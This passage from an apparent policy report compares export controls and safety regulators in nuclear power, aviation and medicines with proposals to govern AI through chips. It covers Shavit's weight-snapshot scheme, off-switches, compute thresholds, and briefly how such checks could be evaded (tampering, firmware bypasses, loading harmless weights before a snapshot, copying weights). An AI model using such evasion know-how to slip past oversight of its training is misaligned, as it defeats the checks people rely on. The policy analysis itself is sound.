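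A tenfold gap amounts to about five years of progress at the usual rate, which could be a substantial delay for a weapons programme. But Russia also had severe economic problems and few customers for supercomputers, so its industry would probably have lagged even without the controls. It is similarly hard to tell how much Western restrictions on technology exports contributed during the Cold War, when the Soviet bloc's computers fell far behind.

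Smuggling suggests that at least some buyers could not easily find a substitute for American computers, but it also shows that export controls did not always stop them from getting the machines. Exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move computers from the laboratory to a civilian centre in the same town.

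How much a delay mattered depended on the weapon. A country building its first, simple nuclear bomb could design it on a personal computer, according to an Energy Department study that GAO summarises. China stood to gain most from faster machines, because it already had test data and wanted more advanced warheads. The controls therefore seem to have slowed some sophisticated military work for a few years in the 1990s, but the case that they still did so after 2000 is much weaker.

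### Weak encryption for export

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key. Someone without the key can try every possible one, so security depends partly on the key's length. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes, but would need about 10²² years for a 128-bit key.

For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption products only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. The limit was supposed to keep foreign messages readable by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, but it also let others read them. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

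The weak version spread because encryption only works if both sides use the same method. A web browser and a website agree on one at the start of each connection. An American bank with customers abroad had to accept export-grade encryption, because those customers' browsers might offer nothing better. Engineers therefore wrote the weak options into the shared standards for secure web connections. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) recounts that the 1999 version still included them. The government relaxed the limits around then, but nobody had to remove the old options, and they seemed harmless because a modern browser would never choose one.

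In March 2015, a team led by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at the French research institute INRIA disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker sits between the browser and the website, for example on a public wireless network, and alters the browser's opening message so that it asks for export-grade encryption. The website replies with a 512-bit key of the kind once approved for export. That is too short for this type of key, because attackers can break it by factoring a large number, which is much quicker than guessing. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key it didn't request. The attacker then factors the key and can read or change what passes between the browser and the website.

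LWN, a technology news site, reported that the flaw affected Apple's Safari browser and Android browsers. About 12% of popular websites were vulnerable, according to Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015). One of them was the public website of the NSA, which had pushed for weak export encryption.

Two months later, researchers announced a related attack called Logjam. This time the weakness was in the standard itself, so even a browser without bugs could be at risk. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) explains how an attacker could downgrade a connection to an export-grade form of Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a key. Many websites used the same large prime number in this method, so an attacker could do the hardest calculation once and then break individual connections quickly. Doing that calculation for the most common prime was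 enough to threaten 80% of the servers that still offered the export option.

These figures count the websites that were exposed, not the people who were attacked. Careless programming was partly to blame, since software makers had 15 years to delete the old options. But neither attack would have been possible without the options that the export rules created. Officials adopted those rules for national security, yet they left Americans less secure long after enforcement ended.

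### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for use in telephones. It encrypted calls with an 80-bit key, far stronger than the export limit allowed. But each chip also had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Officials with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. The scheme was voluntary, and the administration hoped that large government orders would make the chip a standard.

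In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in the part of the design that gave officials access. A user could keep the strong encryption while preventing officials from recovering the key, so criminals could have used the government's chip to evade surveillance.

A redesign might have fixed the weakness, but the scheme had deeper problems. Few people wanted to buy the chip. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed it, and outsiders couldn't properly check the encryption because the NSA kept the method secret. Foreign customers had no reason to choose a telephone that American officials could listen in on. Anyone, including the criminals and spies the chip was meant to help catch, could already get strong encryption software without a government key. By 1996 the chip had effectively failed, though officials kept looking for other ways to read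 encrypted messages.

### What carries over to AI chips

The supply of AI chips is much easier to control than anything in these three cases. Anyone can copy encryption software for free, but a new producer of leading AI chips would need a factory comparable to TSMC's. The best chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so they will not appear in home computers as supercomputer performance did in the Power Mac.

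Concentrated production is not enough to make controls work. A handful of companies also made the fastest computers in the 1990s, but the controls failed because buyers could build a substitute from ordinary parts. The comparison with AI therefore depends on how well uncontrolled hardware can replace controlled chips, and at present it is a poor substitute. Clustering ordinary computers cost little extra in 2000, whereas Plan A estimates that training a leading AI model on consumer hardware would tie up a sizeable share of the world's phones and computers. BIS's remote-access rule also sensibly addresses the old problem of clusters by setting its limit on total computing power rather than on each machine.

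Raising limits as technology spreads would be more dangerous in a safety regime than it was under the old controls. Those controls were meant to preserve a lead over other countries, so it made sense to stop requiring a license for a computer once anybody could buy one. But a safety cap would be meant to prevent dangerous training runs, and a dangerous amount of computing power doesn't become safe when more people can afford it. As algorithms improved, officials would have to tighten the cap every few years against the wishes of a growing number of users. The computer controls offer no example of such tightening, since all seven changes between 1994 and 2002 went in the direction industry wanted.

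The encryption cases are most relevant to proposals to build location checks or off-switches into AI chips. Software makers could remove export-grade encryption with an update once they knew about the danger, but a fault in a chip's circuits may last as long as the chip does. A flaw in an off-switch could let an attacker shut down American data centres as well as foreign ones. Officials considered similar ideas for supercomputers, but experts told GAO in 2000 that a buyer left alone with a monitoring device could tamper with it undetected, and that even a working device could not show what a computer was being used for.

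Buyers could ignore Clipper because they had alternatives, but AI developers have few, so a government could probably make built-in controls compulsory, at least until Chinese chips improve. Compulsory controls would not have to win over buyers, as Clipper did, which makes technical testing more important. It would help to publish the design of an off-switch and pay outsiders to attack it before any chip ships. Blaze took about a year to find the weakness in Clipper, when many people were looking for one, while the weakness behind FREAK went unnoticed for more than a decade in software that people used every day.

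## The record in nuclear power, aviation and medicines

The old controls on computers and encryption served national security, so they provide little evidence of how a government performs when its aim is safety. The United States has regulated the safety of nuclear power, aircraft and medicines for more than sixty years. Both sides of the argument about AI draw on this history. Tabarrok cites nuclear power as a warning, and Alexander cites controlled medicines as reassurance.

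### One agency to promote nuclear power and police it

In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing its plants. The conflict between these roles became public in 1972, at hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would stop a reactor from melting if it lost its water. Several of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted the assumptions behind its standards.

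Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the following January and took over licensing and inspection. Research, promotion and the weapons plants went to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

The split did not immediately change the regulators' habits, since many of them moved to the NRC. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

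Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but nobody made sure that other plants learned from it. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the AEC's old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC four years after it had been given a separate safety mandate.

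### Safer plants, and fewer of them

After the accident, the NRC stationed inspectors at every plant and required better training for operators, clearer control rooms and tested evacuation plans. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which circulates reports of mishaps and grades each plant. A plant's grade affects what its owner pays for insurance. Utilities had a selfish reason to want strict grading, because a meltdown at the worst-run plant might have closed all the others.

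In 1980, a typical US reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year. By the 2000s, that happened less than once a year. Average output rose from about 56% of the maximum to about 90%, and there is no confirmed case of a member of the public dying from radiation released by a US commercial reactor. Regulation was not the only cause of this record. Operators gained experience, and as some states opened their electricity markets to competition, unreliable plants lost more money.

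The NRC still sometimes put an owner's costs first. In 2001, its staff suspected cracks in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor and wanted an inspection by the end of the year. The owner preferred to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring, and the NRC agreed to a delay until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs.

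Construction of new reactors in the United States almost stopped. Utilities cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for about thirty years. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Stricter rules contributed to the decline in construction, but slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates had already reduced orders before Three Mile Island.

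Failing to build a nuclear plant can also lead to deaths. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that European coal power killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power killed fewer than 0.1. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaced coal at that death rate, it would prevent almost 200 deaths a year. Modern American coal plants are cleaner, and gas would have replaced some of them anyway. But the NRC's safety record doesn't include deaths from coal plants that reactors would have replaced, so a regulator can look successful while making the public less safe overall.

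### The order to overhaul the NRC

Both parties have responded to the lack of construction. A 2024 law required the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gives the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. If that is right, the order brings back part of the dual mandate that Congress ended in 1974. Three weeks later, the president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

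The new rules are arriving in stages. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency published a 553-page proposal that may be its most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation. A proposal reported in September would change the rules for existing plants as well as new ones. Its stated aims are to remove outdated requirements and match rules more closely to risk (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

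The first major change to become final, in October, lets applicants support their case with test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have already authorised. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and point out any differences from the demonstration reactor that could affect safety. This seems a sensible way to save work, as long as the NRC's staff have time to check the differences.

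A November rule is more worrying for independence. Since the 1950s, outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards have reviewed reactor hazards for the government. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will now concentrate on significant safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" designs. The committee's chairman supports the change, and experts may well do better work on fewer cases. But somebody has to decide which designs count as novel, and that decision can go badly wrong, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX.

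It is too early to know whether the overhaul will make plants less safe, because serious accidents are so rare that years could pass before a weaker rule caused one. The NRC had a separate safety mandate for fifty years, yet a president changed its direction with one order, so an AI regulator's priorities may not last either.

### Where the government policed itself

The AEC's weapons plants stayed outside the NRC's authority after 1974. The AEC and its successors owned them, hired contractors to run them and decided for themselves whether the plants were safe.

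The Hanford site in Washington state began making plutonium for bombs in 1944. It released about 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine, most of it in the first few years, compared with about 15 curies from the accident at Three Mile Island. In December 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released several thousand curies in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind learned of it in 1986.

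The government made plutonium parts for bombs at Rocky Flats in Colorado, and illegal handling of waste there was not exposed until the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant in 1989. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. The Department of Energy expects to spend more than $500 billion cleaning up its old sites.

This is close to a natural experiment, since the same country handled the same kinds of material in the same decades with and without an outside regulator. But the two cases also differed in other ways. Making plutonium is dirtier than generating electricity, Hanford began during a war, and its managers knew much less about radiation than their successors did. Secrecy also kept away the journalists, lawyers and neighbours who helped hold civilian operators to account.

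Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee the nuclear weapons sites, but the board can only make recommendations. An AI chip regime that exempted military data centres would put them in much the same position as the weapons sites. Secrecy would be easiest to justify there, and outsiders would be least likely to discover a dangerous project.

### How flying became safer

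Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that, worldwide, an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, halving about every nine years. In the United States, commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the twenty years to 2018, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry.

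Better engines and airlines' fear of losing customers explain some of the improvement. Regulation also contributed, through a routine of investigating crashes and using the findings to add precautions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes recommendations but cannot impose them. It has been fully independent of the Transportation Department since 1975, so it can blame the FAA, which is part of that department, without needing permission. Pilots can also report near misses confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them.

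The FAA also had a dual mandate until 1996, when a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. After the crash, Congress removed most of the agency's duty to promote aviation and made safety its highest priority. Safety kept improving, but it had already been improving for decades, so the change in the law probably had a fairly small effect on the trend.

### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

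Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight less than five months later, killed 346 people. The fullest account of the regulatory failure is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, so its political judgements come from one party, but it relies heavily on Boeing's records.

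Boeing had put larger engines on an old design, which affected how the plane handled. It added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and the software kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual with the FAA's approval. The FAA officials who agreed to this did not know that Boeing had just made the software more powerful.

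Manufacturers do much of the FAA's checking. For more than fifty years, the FAA has authorised some of their employees to confirm on its behalf that a design meets the rules. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%). In a company survey that year, 39% of the Boeing employees doing this work said they had felt "undue pressure".

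One of these employees had agreed in 2013 to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more scrutiny and more pilot training. Four of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, while federal guidelines assumed a response time of four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

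The FAA's staff had little confidence in the arrangement. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of employees in its certification service thought the agency was under too much outside influence and that this affected safety. The Transportation Department's inspector general had also warned that FAA oversight focused on minor matters such as paperwork errors.

After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded it before the FAA did.

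Delegation seems to work for familiar technology, where both sides know what to check. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and US airlines had just had the safest decade in their history. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the overall system was effective. The disaster is better explained by Boeing's ability to pass off an unfamiliar system as a familiar one than by delegation alone. Delegation is therefore less likely to work for AI, because companies know far more than officials and new models keep behaving in unfamiliar ways.

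### What has changed in aviation since

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA more say over which company employees act on its behalf, and bans companies from pressuring those employees. The law did not fix Boeing's factories, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had not put its bolts back. Nobody died, but the FAA capped production at 38 of the planes a month until October 2025. The cap was stronger action than the agency took before 2019, when it settled 13 investigations of Boeing for an initial $12 million.

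On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet's crew were qualified and the plane was in good order, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The failures were mainly in operations the government ran itself. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026) reports that the FAA had placed a helicopter route beside a runway approach and had not acted on data showing repeated close encounters there or on warnings from local controllers.

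The FAA both operates air traffic control and oversees its safety, so this case resembles the weapons sites more than Boeing. Unlike the weapons sites, though, aviation has an outside investigator, the NTSB. Within a year, it had published 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them addressed to the FAA.

FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* reports that the FAA had already removed the route, restricted helicopters, slowed arrivals and added controllers. Other changes are taking longer. A system that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Funk's (2026) *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that Congress did not agree to require such systems on civilian aircraft until November 2026, and had still not settled the rules for military aircraft. Funk adds that the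 Army helicopter was not broadcasting its location because of security concerns, even though it was on a training flight.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In September 1960, the Merrell company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the month before. By law, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey repeatedly ruled that the application was incomplete, and each ruling restarted the 60 days. Merrell contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to her superiors, who supported her.

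Kelsey thought the evidence of thalidomide's safety was poor, and she became more suspicious when British doctors reported nerve damage, but she didn't know that the drug caused birth defects. A German doctor made that connection in November 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. The drug affected about 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States. Kelsey could prevent the harm without understanding it because the company had to prove that its product was safe, whereas an official who had to prove a danger first would have acted too late.

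Even so, Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand doctors. It called this research, which the law allowed with almost no supervision. An AI law that covered only the release of models could leave a similar gap, since developers can use a model widely inside the company before they release it.

The thalidomide scandal led Congress to pass the 1962 drug amendments. Companies now had to show in controlled trials that a drug worked, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with the disaster. It came largely from a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on before the scandal, as part of his campaign against drug companies' prices and conduct. Frightened legislators tend to pass whatever bill is ready, so AI safety advocates have reason to prepare a good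 one in advance.

### What the law cost in new drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the amendments in 1973. He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and compared the prediction with the actual number. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. He also judged from sales that doctors had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before the law. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

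Later research suggests that he overestimated the cost and underestimated the benefit. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, American rules account for a factor of about two. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 older products, it found 1,051 of them (about 31%) ineffective, so sales had been a poor guide to whether a drug worked.

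Some evidence also supports Peltzman. After a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, it approved drugs faster. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs took away at most 56,000. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that same year that drugs approved just before the new review deadlines were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, although FDA staff disputed their data. The law seems to have helped by adding reviewers, though its deadlines may have done some harm.

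The FDA's most serious recent failure of this kind involved the painkiller Vioxx, which it approved in 1999. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. Anyone who showed that the drug was dangerous also showed that the FDA had made a mistake in approving it.

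Critics often say the FDA is too cautious because the public blames it for harmful drugs but never notices the patients who die waiting for good ones. AI regulators would lean towards safety if they faced the same incentive, but it depends on visible victims. Until an AI system causes a disaster, an official who delays a training run will anger a company and perhaps the president, and nobody will be able to identify the people the delay saved.

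### Five features that helped

The three industries differ in how well their regulators can learn about danger and act on it. AI hardware has no safety regulator yet, so the last column of the table describes the US export-control agency, BIS, and the conditions it works under.

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Medicines | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety mandate | Since 1975, but weaker since 2025 | Mostly since 1996, though the FAA also runs air traffic control | Yes | No; BIS has security and economic aims |
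| Frequent, visible failures | Few disasters, many reported mishaps | Yes | Partly; side effects can look like ordinary illness | Many AI mishaps, but smugglers hide theirs |
| Independent accident investigator | No permanent one | Yes, the NTSB | No | No |
| Staff able to check firms' work | Yes, with inspectors at every plant | Partly; firms' employees do much of it | Yes; reviewers reanalyse trial data | For chips, to some extent; for models, no |
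| Legal liability | Yes, but capped at about $16 billion per accident | Yes | Yes, with exceptions such as vaccines | Largely untested for AI harms |

BIS doesn't fully have any of the five. A new law could give it a safety mandate and more experts. An independent investigator would also be fairly easy to create. At present, an AI company can choose its own investigator, as OpenAI did when it brought in METR after the attack on Hugging Face.

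Frequent failures are harder to supply, because officials can't safely arrange them. As a statistical rule of thumb, about 3N attempts without an accident are needed to be 95% sure that the accident rate is below one in N. US airlines make more than 10 million flights a year, so four months without a fatal crash would show that the rate is below one in a million. If developers carried out 20 leading training runs a year, it would take 150 years without a catastrophe to show that the risk was below one in 1,000 per run. Regulators will have to learn from near misses instead, so it is important that companies report them.

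No single feature seems essential. Nuclear power has done well with limited liability and no permanent accident investigator. Having several features does not guarantee success either. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, it had a safety mandate, an outside investigator and manufacturers that faced lawsuits, but its staff did not understand the flight-control system that later contributed to two crashes. A lack of expertise would probably hurt an AI regulator most, since the other four features mostly help after something has gone wrong.

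### Why these cases give no base rate

The success rate of safety regulators would be a natural starting estimate for AI, but three famous cases can't provide it, partly because people write about failures more than successes. Suppose that 70 of 100 regulators do well and 30 do badly, and that half of the bad ones but only a tenth of the good ones each have a book written about them. That makes 15 books about failures and seven about successes. Someone who read all 22 would think that 68% of regulators fail, when the true figure is 30%.

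The answer also depends on what counts as a case and on the date of the assessment. The FAA could count as one success with a few lapses, or each aircraft it certified could count as a separate success or failure. The AEC might have looked like a success ten years after it began licensing private reactors.

A base rate also depends on the reference class, the group of past cases with which a new one is compared. An AI chip regulator could belong with nuclear safety agencies, because it would try to prevent disasters, or with export-control offices, because it would track goods that smugglers want. It could also belong with arms-control inspectorates if it worked under a treaty. Nuclear safety agencies have a much better record than the export-control offices described so far. None of these choices is obviously right, so anyone who offers a base rate should give results for several reference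 classes.

### What systematic studies find

ANZSOG's *The fatal flaws that stop regulators from succeeding* observes that there is no generally accepted way to assess regulators' effectiveness and no consistent record for comparing them over time.

The closest thing to a broad comparison is *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), which covers 144 US federal agencies. It uses grades that the White House budget office gave to 1,062 government programmes between 2002 and 2008 for how well they met their goals. The average score out of 100 was 47.9 for the 38 regulators that also had other major functions, 63.3 for the 11 that only regulated, and 56.2 for agencies that did no regulating.

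This gives only moderate support to the usual suspicion of dual mandates. With just 11 pure regulators, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about one point to 30. Scores also vary widely within each group. If they roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen regulator with several functions would outscore a randomly chosen pure regulator about 29% of the time.

The budget office that gave the grades worked for a Republican president, and Carrigan found that agencies with conservative reputations scored higher. The difference between an agency like the Labor Department and one like the Interior Department was about 11 points, slightly more than the estimated penalty of 9.5 points for combining regulation with other work. Carrigan allowed for this bias in calculating the penalty. A more serious problem is that an agency can meet its official goals without making anyone safer, as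 BIS could if it were graded on how quickly it processed licences.

Carrigan doesn't conclude that governments should always split such agencies, because separate agencies can find it harder to coordinate when their work overlaps. An agency's priorities also depend on what politicians and the public want. His main example is the Minerals Management Service, which both regulated offshore drilling and collected government revenue from it. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but Carrigan also stresses the political and public pressure for more drilling. His 2017 book of the same name develops this challenge to the idea that competing missions explain regulatory disasters.

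His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), suggests that agencies struggle mostly when their programmes force them to treat the same people in conflicting ways. That would happen to BIS if it had to both help Nvidia sell chips abroad and investigate Nvidia's customers. A separate safety agency would avoid this conflict, but it would need BIS's records of who has the chips, and it would still answer to the same president and Congress.

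Random inspections make it possible to measure the effect of one part of regulation. California's workplace safety agency chose some dangerous workplaces for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of them with 409 similar uninspected workplaces, and reported in *Science* in 2012 that inspections cut injuries by 9.4% with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the agency chose the workplaces at random, the result can't be explained by inspectors picking ones that were about to improve. An AI chip regulator could choose some of its data-centre inspections in the same way and find out within a few years whether they reduced security lapses. Catastrophes would be too rare for the regulator to measure the effect of inspections on them this way.

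## How far control of chips carries over to the safety of models

Nuclear inspectors examine reactors and aviation inspectors examine planes, but chip inspectors examine the equipment on which a company trains and runs its models, not the models themselves. Even a chip regulator as skilled and independent as the best nuclear or aviation agencies would have this problem. Inspecting chips is a bit like checking how much electricity a drug factory uses, which gives a rough idea of how much the factory could produce but doesn't show whether its medicines are safe.

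### What officials can learn from chips

Officials can use registration and inspection to learn how many AI chips a company has, where they are and who owns them. A cloud provider knows a little more because it bills customers for usage, but Lennart Heim says in the 80,000 Hours Podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that the provider normally sees only "how many chips for how many hours". Netflix, for example, rents computers from Amazon, a direct competitor in video, because it trusts that Amazon can't see what Netflix does on them.

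Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days. At full speed, the chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 6 × 10²⁵ at a more realistic 40% of that speed. An official who saw the bill would know that the customer could have trained a very large model, but not whether it had, because a company that spent the 90 days answering chatbot questions would get the same bill.

These records also don't show what aims a model has picked up in training, how thoroughly its developer has tested it, or how employees use it before release. To learn any of that, officials need either another source or much more information from the chips.

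### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to get more information from chips without making companies hand over their secrets. At random moments, the firmware, which is the software built into each chip, would briefly pause the chip and copy whatever part of the model's weights is in its memory. The company would keep the copy, and the firmware would record a hash, a short code calculated from it. The company couldn't later pass off different weights as the originals, because they would produce a different hash. The timing has to be random, or the company could load harmless weights just before each copy.

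The company must also keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the company has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. The two sides then check that the training described in the transcript would have produced the hashed weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they need a test that takes less. Designing one that also keeps the company's data private is one of the problems Shavit leaves open. Finally, governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can train a model on undeclared chips.

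Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of a company's chips. Suppose the company owns 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for an illegal run. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of the 1,000 will have made at least one after 30 days. Inspectors who examine 240 of the 100,000 chips at random would have about a 90% chance of finding evidence.

For the whole world, Shavit assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end, again with a 90% chance, would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run, so about 23 inspectors could enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations. The 90% chance applies only to runs of at least twice the limit.

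If the scheme worked, it would make control of chips much more relevant to safety. A verified training transcript identifies the finished model, so officials could check whether the training data included code for cyberattacks, how much of the training used reinforcement learning, and how well the model did on agreed tests of dangerous abilities. A government could then refuse to approve a training run unless the developer met certain safety conditions. Officials would still have to choose the tests, and the transcript wouldn't show how the model will behave in situations nobody tested.

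Chip controls have other gaps. AI chips can also do work such as climate modelling, which firmware can't reliably distinguish from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from the controls. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Anyone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, so inspectors would have to look for signs of tampering. Once a developer has trained a model, people can copy its weights without leaving any trace on the original chips. Schneider-Joseph's doubts about separating dangerous uses from harmless ones in private also apply here, although checking large training runs is easier than checking every use of a chip.

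### Controls built into chips today

The chip controls closest to being ready for use provide the least information about model safety. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Knowing a chip's location would help against smuggling, but it would not make a dangerous model any safer. According to Ansari's 2026 survey, the controls that could limit training, such as metering and off-switches, still needed research.

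In 2021, Nvidia used firmware to slow down cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, a precedent that Shavit cites. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that switched off the limit on one card, and by 2022 miners had a program that bypassed it completely. A government that wanted to train a secret model would have far more money and patience than people trying to mine cryptocurrency cheaply.

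Heim complains that policymakers "just always love hardware" and assume it will work. He points out that the iPhone's security took years to build, and guesses that somebody could still pay $100 million for a way to break into one. He is more hopeful about chips in cloud data centres, because customers never touch them. The provider can reset the hardware after each rental. Its power to suspend an account also gives a government much of what an off-switch would, and requires no new technology. That power doesn't help when the cloud provider is itself the developer, as Google is.

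### How compute thresholds trigger safety duties

Compute thresholds are the main legal link between hardware and safety. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model doesn't belong in that category. The Commission can also add models below the threshold. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these developers must address risks that include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

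California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the European penalties.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks and protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; tell the state about catastrophic risks from internal use |
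| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Both laws rely on developers to calculate and declare their own training computation. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the Act's most demanding duties depend on such declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. Chip records could help, at least by exposing a developer that reported only 10²⁴ operations after renting 20,000 H100s for three months and couldn't say what else it had used them for.

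### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

How long a threshold stays useful depends on how fast better training methods reduce the computation an ability needs. Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. On that estimate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth as much in two years:

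10²⁶ ÷ 2^(24/8) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵

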